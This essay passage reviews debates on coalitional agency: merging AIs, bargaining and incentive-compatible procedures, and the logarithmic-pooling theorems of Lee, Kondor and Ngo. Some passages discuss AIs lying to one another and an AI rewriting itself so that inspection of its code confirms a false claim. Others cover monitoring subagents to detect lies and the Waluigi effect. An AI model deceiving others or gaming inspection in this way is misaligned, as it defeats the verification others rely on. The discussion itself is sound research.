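Suppose that Alice and Bob's utilities are the square roots of their shares, so that each extra slice is worth less than the one before. An equally weighted sum is now highest when they split the cake evenly. If Alice's weight is 2/3 and Bob's is 1/3, the merged agent maximizes (2/3)√a + (1/3)√(1 − a), and the best value of a is 4/5. The all-or-nothing result therefore comes from linear utility. With square-root utilities, the bargain can produce any division, depending on the weights, and the merged agent is still an expected utility maximizer.

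One commenter on Ngo's post argued that even the linear case is less troubling than it looks. If Alice's utility is linear in cake, she should accept a 50% chance of slightly more than twice as much cake. Two equally powerful agents could therefore agree to give all the cake to whoever turns out to be cheaper to supply. Suppose their budget buys 12 cakes for the cheaper one or 10 for the other, and each is equally likely to be the cheaper one. Each then expects 6 cakes if the whole budget goes to the cheaper one, compared with 5.5 if they split it evenly.

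Wei Dai, a computer engineer, had already suggested in *trade or merge?* (2008) that AIs might prefer merging to trading. Two months later, Dai's *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (2008) gave a stronger example than the cake. One AI wants to turn at least 60% of the accessible universe into paperclips, and another wants to do the same with staples. Each gets a utility of 1 if it succeeds and 0 otherwise, so splitting the universe in half gives both 0. An AI that maximized the sum of their utilities would pursue whichever goal was even slightly more likely to succeed, so the AI with the other goal would refuse to merge. They need something close to a coin toss between the two goals, and the merged agent would have to prefer that toss to either sure outcome.

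In another of Dai's examples, two AIs disagree about the combination to a safe. The contents are worth 3 to each of them, and trying a combination costs 2. Each is 90% confident in a different combination, so each expects its own to yield 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, which is more than the cost. A merged agent that averaged their beliefs would give each combination a probability of 45% and expect only 1.35, so it would try neither. Here too, the original AIs would rather not merge.

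A later commenter pointed out a simple solution to the first example. Both AIs hand over their power, toss a coin they both trust, and build an AI that maximizes the winner's utility function. The final agent is an ordinary expected utility maximizer, and only the decision to toss the coin violates independence.

### Lies, broken deals and fair procedures

Ngo agreed with the points about linear utility and said he had been "a bit lazy" in phrasing the example. His main concern was how quickly such deals fail when bargaining is less than ideal. Members have reason to lie about themselves, or even to deceive themselves. Once a member realizes it will get no more cake, it has reason to break the deal. Outsiders can also interfere. For example, an ally of Alice's might offer the coalition cheaper pies if Alice is the one who eats them. Ngo said that these problems are messy details in the standard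 theory, but that in coalitional agency they are hints that the standard theory is missing something.

In Ngo's example, each agent would lie by exaggerating how hard it is to supply with cake. But if the agent that is easier to supply gets everything, each would do better to pretend to be easy to supply. The general point that agents have an incentive to lie still holds, since in most cases the only way to learn an agent's utilities is to ask.

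Ngo concluded that agents who can't guarantee one another's honesty will want an incentive-compatible procedure, in which each participant does best by being honest. He suggested several simple options. Each subagent could control one type of decision, or a random draw could decide who controls each. Subagents could vote between two options, or one could choose which of the others to delegate to. A coalition could also use different methods for different decisions. All of these procedures give members control that extends to problems nobody foresaw during the bargaining.

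He compared four forms that a combined agent might take:

| Form | Advantages | Disadvantages |
|---|---|---|
| A full policy, with an action for every situation | Pareto optimal | Doesn't extend to new problems |
| An expected utility maximizer | Obeys the axioms | Inflexible; no method for building it from its members |
| A decision procedure | Flexible; members can build it | Vulnerable to strategic behavior; hard to reason about |
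| An incentive-compatible procedure | Flexible; members can build it; stable under strategic behavior | Hard to design or reason about |

Ngo thought members could choose a decision procedure by applying the ordinary tools of bargaining theory, including the Nash solution, to the possible procedures rather than to outcomes. He knew of little existing work on this.

Ngo's best-known example of an incentive-compatible procedure, "I cut, you choose", isn't strictly incentive-compatible, because the cutter can sometimes gain by cutting dishonestly. Suppose a cake is half chocolate and half vanilla. Alice likes both equally, and Bob only cares about chocolate. If Alice cuts honestly, into two pieces she values equally, she gets half the value of the cake. If she knows Bob's taste, she can put 51% of the chocolate in one piece and everything else in the other. Bob takes the first piece, and Alice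 gets 74.5% of the value by her own measure. The chooser always does best by taking the piece he prefers, and an honest cutter is sure of at least half. But honest cutting is only guaranteed to be the cutter's best strategy in simpler cases, such as a uniform cake where both people just want the bigger piece.

One commenter thought that incentive compatibility could not define a coalition, because any procedure can be made incentive compatible. By the revelation principle, a standard result in economics, one can build each participant's strategy into the rules. Participants then report their true preferences, and the rules apply whatever misreporting they would otherwise have done themselves. The commenter also accused Ngo of confusing mechanisms with outcomes. Under ideal conditions, a market reaches an efficient outcome even though nobody reports a utility function, so a coalition might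 act like a utility maximizer without being built as one.

The second criticism seems logically correct to me. Ngo's argument can establish only that the difficulty of eliciting utilities rules out one way to build a utility maximizer, and there may be others.

### The Pareto frontier and provable source code

Another commenter argued that merging agents should end up as a utility maximizer however they bargain. They will want to reach the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes in which nobody can do better without someone else doing worse, because otherwise a different merger would benefit both. Since agents can randomize, any mixture of two achievable results is also achievable, so every point on the frontier maximizes some weighted sum of their utilities. They can merge directly into the agent that maximizes that sum where the frontier curves, but may need to toss a coin before merging where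 it is straight, as in the linear cake example.

This argument is compatible with Garrabrant's. His couple's plan also maximizes a weighted sum of their utilities, with the wife's counting about 3.7 times as much as the husband's. With the utilities above, Boston is the better fallback if that ratio is below 3, and Atlanta is better if it is above 3. The product rule in effect sets the ratio at 2 when California is not an option and at about 3.7 when it is. Such a coalition violates independence when its choices are compared across different sets of options, but once it has settled on a complete plan, it can act just like a utility maximizer.

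Ngo answered that real agents often can't settle on a complete plan. A married couple who divide up their responsibilities will sometimes act inconsistently because they haven't had a chance to talk. They could get closer to the Pareto frontier by making one of them a dictator who takes the other's wishes into account. But the dictator would have little incentive to keep doing so, and the other spouse would object. Democracies accept inefficiency for the same reason. Ngo said he was interested in mergers that agents can form as they are, and that these need a standard of rationality other than Pareto optimality.

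Dai replied that AIs might be able to trust each other through what he called secure joint construction, an idea he credited to Tim Freeman. AI A proves its source code to AI B by agreeing to be replaced by a new AI that both watch being built. A then shuts down and gives the new AI its resources. In Dai's version for mergers, B does the same, and the new AI runs code that both have approved. If one of them fails to hand over its resources, the new AI can act exactly as the other would have alone, so neither gains by cheating.

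Ngo objected that this works only if the source code contains an explicit utility function. If the AI is a neural network that nobody can interpret, inspecting the code does not reveal its goals. Even an explicit utility function leaves room for manipulation. An AI might claim that it gets very angry without cake, then rewrite itself to make the claim true. Inspecting its code would then confirm the claim and give it a better bargaining position.

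Dai suggested basing the merger on what each AI originally wanted, which a superintelligence could probably infer from historical records and simulations. Ngo doubted this, because more intelligent agents are also better at deception, and a change in behavior may be sincere or a disguise. Another commenter thought that AIs might develop ways to reveal their internals to each other only if both do so, and that those able to credibly give up deception would get better deals. The dispute therefore depends on whether advanced AIs will be able to verify one another's goals.

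Dai also worried that if utility maximizers merge easily, other agents, including humans, will feel pressure to become utility maximizers before they understand their own values. Ngo at first doubted that AIs with explicit utility functions would be competitive. He then considered companies, which merge fairly easily because they have a simple goal, shareholder value. He also considered countries joined by royal marriages, where the rulers' interests were treated as the nation's. He concluded that agents merge easily more because others can read their goals than because they maximize expected utility.

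### Wyeth's defense of the ordinary picture

Cole Wyeth, who studies the theory of AIXI, had already responded to remarks Ngo made at an agent foundations conference in early March 2025. Wyeth understood Ngo to be claiming that agents consist of cooperating subagents, that an agent needs them to handle domains where it must invent new concepts, and that AIXI is therefore irrelevant to understanding agency. As far as Wyeth knew, Ngo had not yet written these claims down.

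Wyeth's first objection was that useful agents without subagents already exist. A basic chess engine searches through possible moves and scores positions with a fixed formula. MC-AIXI-CTW, a practical approximation of AIXI, learns various simple games from scratch, and its beliefs are clearly separate from its reward. He also pointed out that if every agent consisted of smaller agents, the division would never end.

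Ngo answered that the regress ends with agents in very simple domains, such as recognizing shapes or picking up a cup. The cup agent plans about a second ahead, so there is little difference between a heuristic and a planner. He was willing to call it a utility maximizer of limited scope, with a utility of 1 for picking up the cup, 0 for failing and −10 for knocking it over. His answer implies that some agents are not coalitions, so the claim has to be about agents that form new concepts.

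Wyeth also argued that a tight coalition stops looking like a coalition. The Portuguese man o' war is a colony of organisms with specialized jobs, but people mistake it for a jellyfish because it behaves like a single animal. Wyeth expected strong optimization to turn subagents into "gears" in the same way. He also thought a coalition based on Nash bargaining would be unstable, since its members could pick a leader at random and together become a VNM agent.

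Ngo replied that a random leader is very far from the Pareto frontier. Whether this is true depends on the utilities. In the linear cake example, a random leader leaves Alice and Bob with 0.5 each in expectation, which is on the frontier. With square-root utilities they still get 0.5 each, but an even split would give each of them about 0.71. Ngo also agreed that coalitions can collapse, as when countries become dictatorships, but said that countries that avoid this tend to overtake those that don't. Another commenter answered that democracies have been dominant only since about the eighteenth century, and might lose their advantage once AI can do most human work.

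As evidence from practice, Wyeth observed that the best game-playing systems are not built by combining ten learning agents. He added that mixture-of-experts models, which send each input to a few of many specialized subnetworks, did not seem worthwhile. The second example was a poor one, since leading open-weight language models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 use that design. But the design gives Ngo little support either, because a subnetwork can handle some of the inputs without having goals or bargaining with the others.

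Ngo's main reply was that AIXI-like agents and coalitional agents converge only in the limit of optimality. The chess program Stockfish can play moves that defy ordinary chess intuition because it has calculated so many lines. An agent that plans less perfectly benefits from a subagent that can object to a clever plan because it expects the plan to fail, even if it can't fault the plan on the plan's own terms. Ngo thought AIXI would become relevant again only for agents that plan in the real world as precisely as Stockfish plans in chess, a level he placed well beyond superintelligence.

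Wyeth asked whether this meant that coalitional agents are just good at behaving approximately like agents with beliefs and goals. Ngo said no, arguing that the usual models of such agents can't learn new concepts, so nobody knows what "approximately" means here. He acknowledged that coalitional agency needs much more mathematics before it is a meaningful theory, including an account of which structures subagents would agree on and under what conditions.

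Wyeth later partly changed his mind, becoming increasingly convinced that Bayesianism, the approach behind AIXI, is not a complete theory of intelligence. An ideal Bayesian agent starts with a set of hypotheses that includes the truth, and he came to doubt that an agent inside our universe, with limited time to compute, can do so. He still endorsed Bayesianism where such a set is possible, and was not convinced that coalitions are the right alternative. In 2026 he was still working on AIXI. He wrote posts on what it implies for AI safety and, in July, announced a new organization called AIXI Labs.

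## The programme for a scale-free theory and its first theorems

Ngo wanted the mathematics of coalitional agency to be scale-free, meaning it should apply equally to parts of a mind, whole minds, companies and countries. The decision procedures he had proposed for coalitions make this difficult, because a procedure that turns the members' wishes into decisions may have no beliefs or goals of its own. In that case the coalition isn't an agent by the theory's standards, and the theory can't explain how it joins a larger coalition.

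### Parts and wholes of the same type

In *Hierarchical Agency* (2024), Kulveit had already asked for a theory in which the objects at every level are of the same type. A theory in which agents vote and the result is a contract wouldn't qualify, because a contract isn't an agent. Kulveit counts something as an agent if describing it in terms of beliefs and desires is useful, as it is for an ant colony but not for a random crowd in a shopping mall. He thought game theory handles agents on the same level well, but he knew of nothing as good for relations between levels.

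Kulveit also wanted to describe conflicts between a whole and its parts. In an interview with Filan, *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (2024), he gave the example of a cult that gains agency at its members' expense. The members approve of what they do and their utility functions match the cult's, so a model that only compares utility functions does not show the conflict.

### Active inference and what it leaves out

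Both Kulveit and Ngo looked for a starting point in active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which goals are predictions that an agent makes true by acting. The theory builds on the idea that the brain constantly predicts its sensory inputs. Higher levels of the brain predict the activity of lower ones, and the lower levels send back the prediction errors.

An agent can remove a prediction error by changing either the prediction or the world. If someone predicts that she will be holding a cup of tea and her hand is empty, she can revise the prediction or pick up the cup. Some predictions are fixed, so she can't always revise them. When her body temperature drops, her brain keeps predicting a normal temperature, and the error remains until she warms up. Over time she also learns to predict that she will wear a jacket on cold days, and this prediction works as a goal. Kulveit told Filan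 that neuroscientists largely accept the account of perception but disagree about whether the same mechanism guides action.

Active inference appealed to Kulveit because it treats nearly everything as one type of thing, roughly a belief. Ngo liked that it includes expected utility maximization as a special case. A goal in active inference is a probability distribution over outcomes. If each outcome's utility is the logarithm of its probability under that distribution, the agent picks the actions with the highest expected utility, leaving aside the value of gathering information.

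Ngo thought the theory lacked strategic conflict between goals, though he said his understanding of it was incomplete. Its agents play games against one another while the parts of each agent cooperate, which gives one level a special status. But the biggest obstacle to a goal is often another goal, so any goal that can learn from experience should learn to avoid such conflicts or win them.

### Markets, auctions and votes inside an agent

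Ngo therefore set out to modify an active inference agent to handle internal conflict. He defined a subagent as a roughly consistent cluster of beliefs and goals, which might be as small as someone's beliefs and desires about a single object if the standard of consistency is strict, or as large as a whole ideology if it is looser.

The usual way to resolve disagreements between subagents is to average their predictions, giving more weight to the more confident ones. But a subagent can then gain by anticipating the others' answers and adjusting its own. Ngo wanted incentive-compatible methods, and suggested a different one for each kind of disagreement.

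He proposed a prediction market for combining subagents' beliefs. Suppose a share costs 50 cents and pays $1 if it rains. A subagent that puts the chance of rain at 70% expects to make 20 cents by buying one. Subagents that forecast poorly will lose money over time. Subagents can specialize in what they know best, and can also profit by finding logical inconsistencies between prices.

Actions need a different method because a plan usually works only if every part of it happens. A trader who expects a complicated plan to go ahead can profit by predicting any one step, but a subagent that wants the plan to happen has to coordinate all the steps, so it needs control for a while. If the agent picked the plan with the highest claimed value, subagents would exaggerate. Ngo preferred an auction, based on a framework by Abram Demski and colleagues, in which subagents bid for the right to carry out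 a plan and the winner receives the reward. A subagent that expects a reward of 6 has no reason to bid 10. One commenter objected that a subagent might overbid to mislead its rivals and benefit later.

Markets don't help with values, because no later observation shows who was right. For values, Ngo suggested random-ballot voting, which Toby Newberry and Toby Ord had proposed for moral decisions. Each subagent names its favorite option, and the agent draws one ballot at random, with each subagent's chance proportional to its share of the vote. Without side deals, each subagent does best by naming its true favorite, since its ballot only matters if it is drawn. The result is a probability distribution over outcomes. Active inference also represents goals this way, so the agent can judge a plan by how far its expected results diverge from that distribution.

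Random ballots also encourage compromise. Suppose two subagents have equal shares, and each gives its own favorite a utility of 1, the other's favorite 0 and a third option 0.7. If both vote for their favorites, each expects 0.5. If they agree to vote for the third option, each gets 0.7. Ngo hoped that many such deals would build hierarchical coalitions. But he noted that subagents would then have a reason to start from extreme positions to win bigger concessions. The method therefore stops protecting against strategic behavior once subagents begin to form coalitions, which is when that protection matters most for Ngo's theory.

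Kulveit had raised a related doubt about markets before Ngo's post. He told Filan that he liked how markets and traders influence each other, but thought buying and selling was too narrow a way for them to interact. Traders who can also make deals outside the market behave differently, and parts with less computing power may be outcompeted. Filan pointed out that the auction framework gives every bidder some money, so even a bidder with a long run of bad luck can eventually bid again.

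### The coalitional agency hypothesis

The modified agent's market prices are something like beliefs, and the results of its votes are something like goals, so it could be a subagent of a larger agent. Ngo's coalitional agency hypothesis is that if expected utility maximizers bargained under ideal conditions over how to make decisions together, they would in many cases arrive at a procedure like this one. If so, a coalition of utility maximizers would have beliefs and goals.

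His main evidence was work by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, in which agents with different beliefs bet their influence on their disagreements. Suppose Alice and Bob have a cake to divide. Alice thinks the chance of rain is 90%, and Bob thinks it is 10%. If Alice gets the cake when it rains and Bob gets it when it doesn't, each expects 0.9 of a cake, compared with 0.5 from an even split. Over many bets, the better forecaster gains power. This is a good reason to expect something like a prediction market, but it doesn't show that the agents would choose auctions for actions or random ballots for values. Ngo described all of this work as vague and tentative.

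### From theory to neural networks

Ngo laid out a technical plan with four steps:

1. Develop a mathematical, scale-free theory that describes agents through the interactions of their subagents.
2. Search the weights and activations of neural networks for the patterns of interaction that the theory predicts.
3. Work out what each subagent does, and so map the motivations of advanced AI systems.
4. Monitor the subagents' activity to detect lies and anomalies.

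He compared the second step to earlier research that looked for beliefs inside language models by searching for patterns that probability theory predicts. For the third, he imagined that the top-level subagents might explain 80% of the variance in an AI's choices, and their own subagents 80% of the rest, for a total of 96%. He accepted that monitoring would miss some cases where low-level subagents combine in surprising ways.

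One commenter expected current networks to be "kludgy messes" without neat subagents, even if the theory was good. Another replied that if AI systems converge on a structure of subagents as they become more capable agents, some of that structure should already be detectable amid the noise. This prediction is testable, but it assumes the convergence that the first step is meant to establish. Ngo was working on that step and said he would pursue it even if he thought the others would fail.

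### Agents as probability distributions

The first theorems appear in Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*. Su Hyeong Lee and Risi Kondor, both at the University of Chicago, posted the paper with Ngo in 2025, and it appeared in 2026 at ICML, a leading machine learning conference.

As in active inference, an agent is a probability distribution over a finite set of outcomes, and it acts by sampling from that distribution. Its welfare from an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome. Lee and colleagues chose this measure because training pushes language models to maximize the log probability of text.

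A group forms by logarithmic pooling. For each outcome, the group multiplies the members' probabilities, each raised to the power of that member's weight, then rescales the results to sum to one. The alternative, linear pooling, takes a weighted average. A member benefits from joining if its expected log score is higher under the group's distribution than under its own.

Suppose Alice and Bob are choosing lunch. Both nearly always want pizza, but Alice's second choice is Thai food and Bob's is Mexican. With equal weights, logarithmic pooling multiplies the square roots of their probabilities for each option. This gives 0.04 for Thai, 0.04 for Mexican and 0.90 for pizza. Dividing each by their total, 0.98, makes them sum to 1.

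| Who chooses | Thai | Mexican | Pizza | Alice's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.90 | −0.375 |
| Bob | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.90 | −0.458 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.041 | 0.041 | 0.918 | −0.360 |
| Linear pool | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | −0.417 |

Alice does better in the logarithmic pool than alone, and by symmetry so does Bob. Mexican food becomes more likely, which is bad for her, but the chance of not getting pizza falls from 10% to about 8%, which matters more. Under linear pooling that chance stays at 10%, and Mexican food replaces some of the Thai food.

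However, the gain depends on agents acting at random. If Alice ordered pizza every time, as an expected utility maximizer with her utilities would, she would score log 0.9, or about −0.105, which is better than she could do in any pool. The example shows how a group can benefit agents that sample from their preferences, but not why utility maximizers would form a coalition.

### When everyone can gain

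Lee and colleagues proved that two agents with different distributions can't both gain, or even have one gain without the other losing, if there are only two possible outcomes. Let xᵢ be the probability that agent i gives the first outcome, and x the probability in the logarithmic pool. Agent i's gain is then

(x − xᵢ) × log(xᵢ / (1 − xᵢ)).

The pool's probability x always lies between the two agents' probabilities. If both agents favor the same outcome, the one who favors it more strongly loses, because the group favors it less strongly than that agent does. If they favor opposite outcomes, both lose.

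With three or more outcomes, all the agents can gain. The proof uses a case like the lunch example, where all the agents are nearly certain of a shared default and each has a different second choice. The proof works for any number of agents and any weights, as long as no single agent has all the weight. But for some sets of agents, no choice of weights lets all of them gain.

Under linear pooling, agents with different distributions can never all gain, however many outcomes there are. The weighted average of their gains is always negative, because a mixture of distributions is more uncertain than its components on average and also differs from what the agents want. The paper equates linear pooling with random dictatorship, where a randomly chosen member decides for everyone. In the example, Alice scores −0.375 when she is the dictator and −0.458 when Bob is, for an average of −0.417.

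### Splitting an agent into subagents

Conversely, the paper shows that any agent that assigns every outcome a nonzero probability can be split into any number of distinct subagents whose logarithmic pool is the original agent. All but one of the subagents can be chosen almost freely, and the last is then chosen so that the pool equals the original agent.

This flexibility is a problem for the plan to find subagents in neural networks. For example, the lunch group could be the pool of Alice and Bob, or of someone with no preference and someone who picks pizza 99.6% of the time. Researchers can't tell which pair is real from the group's behavior. Requiring every subagent to benefit rules out the second pair, because the pizza lover would do better alone. But it still leaves infinitely many options, since a small enough change in one subagent can be offset by a change in another without wiping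 out anyone's gain. To find real subagents, researchers would need evidence from inside the network.

An agent can also gain from joining a group while one of its subagents loses. Suppose Alice is an equal pool of two parts. The first prefers Thai food, with probabilities of 0.6 for Thai, 0.1 for Mexican and 0.3 for pizza. The second wants pizza about 99.5% of the time. The first part would score −0.90 alone and scores −1.17 as part of Alice. When Alice joins Bob, her score rises, but the first part's score falls further, to −1.22.

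Lee and colleagues acknowledge that in a fully recursive theory, splitting would ideally preserve everyone's gain, but they leave open when it does. It seems somewhat realistic that splitting does not always preserve everyone's gain, since a country can benefit from a trade agreement that hurts one of its regions. This failure also provides a simple measure of the conflicts between levels that Kulveit wanted to describe. But the model cannot represent a cult's desire for more devoted members, because agents in the model have preferences about outcomes, not about one another.

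### The Waluigi effect

Ngo hoped a successful theory would explain the Waluigi effect, in which training a language model to behave well can make it easier to elicit the opposite behavior. The effect is named after Nintendo's Luigi and his malicious counterpart. Lee and colleagues treat the model as a logarithmic pool of fixed personas whose weights can change. They assume that training raises Luigi's weight while the model's overall behavior stays close to what it was. To offset Luigi's extra influence, personas that oppose him must then gain weight or those that side with him must lose it.

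They conclude that Waluigi's weight must rise if he is the only persona opposed to Luigi and no persona on Luigi's side loses weight. But these conditions contradict the others, because the weights always sum to one. If Luigi gains weight and only Waluigi can lose any, Waluigi's weight has to fall. The argument works if neutral personas, which the wording counts as being on Luigi's side, are allowed to lose weight. Even then, it relies on the model's behavior barely changing, whereas developers who strengthen a good persona usually want the behavior to change.

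According to another theorem, bringing out Waluigi and then suppressing it reduces bad outcomes more than strengthening Luigi alone, for the same small overall change to the model. The paper describes all these results as a theoretical baseline and as approximations that apply to small changes. It also notes that "Luigi" and "Waluigi" are names for components of a probability model, and that these components may not correspond to any identifiable circuit or persona in a real network.

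### How far the theorems advance the programme

The framework meets Kulveit's main requirement, because a pool of distributions is itself a distribution and can be pooled again. Replacing a member with its subagents and dividing its weight appropriately among them leaves the group unchanged. This is progress on the problem that decision procedures may not be agents.

The paper models pooling rather than bargaining. The weights are fixed in advance, and no agent makes an offer, threatens the others or breaks a deal. Ngo criticised active inference for lacking this kind of strategy, so the theorems leave his main question open. Logarithmic pooling also isn't incentive-compatible. If Alice exaggerates her dislike of Mexican food by reporting 0.0002 instead of 0.02, and adds the difference to pizza, her true expected score rises from −0.360 to about −0.223.

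The pool's utility function is also a weighted sum of its members' utility functions, up to a constant, as in Harsanyi's theorem. Ngo had found this way of combining agents too inflexible. It is less rigid here because the group chooses at random, in proportion to its pooled probabilities, and so needn't give everything to one side.

The theorem on linear pooling doesn't rule out the random-ballot voting in Ngo's earlier proposal, even though such voting is close to random dictatorship. A dictator in the paper draws an outcome at random from its distribution instead of naming its favorite, as a voter would. In the lunch example, Alice and Bob would both vote for pizza, so they would get it every time and each score −0.105. Voters can also agree on a compromise beforehand. The theorem does show how much random ballots depend on shared favorites or successful deals.

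### Whether agency is scale-free

In 2026 Ngo still held that the principles of agency are scale-free, and that evidence from economics, sociology and politics can therefore improve technical work on alignment. He added that his research was moving towards more foundational questions than he had expected.

One commenter on his 2025 post doubted this because evolution gives the individual a special status. The parts of an animal have a strong reason to cooperate because they survive and reproduce together or not at all, whereas members of a community have partly separate fates. Developers likewise usually train a language model as a single unit, and its training text reflects the minds of individual humans. The commenter also expected small communities, where everyone knows each other, to work differently from large ones that need a bureaucracy.

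Another commenter thought that selection sets the scale of both planning and cooperation. Companies can plan ten years ahead if no rival could bankrupt them sooner, and ants cooperate within a colony because they are selected together. The commenter added that selection can't explain how millions of people build a country with a space program, and that a theory also needs to cover how far agents generalize their values.

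These objections show that the theory would make different predictions at different scales, but it could still be scale-free. How much the parts share a fate could be one of its variables. This also varies within a body. Filan gave the example of cancer, which Kulveit described as a failure in which one part violates the contract. But if that variable explains most of the difference between a body, a company and a country, the principles they have in common may be of little use for predicting how any of them will behave.
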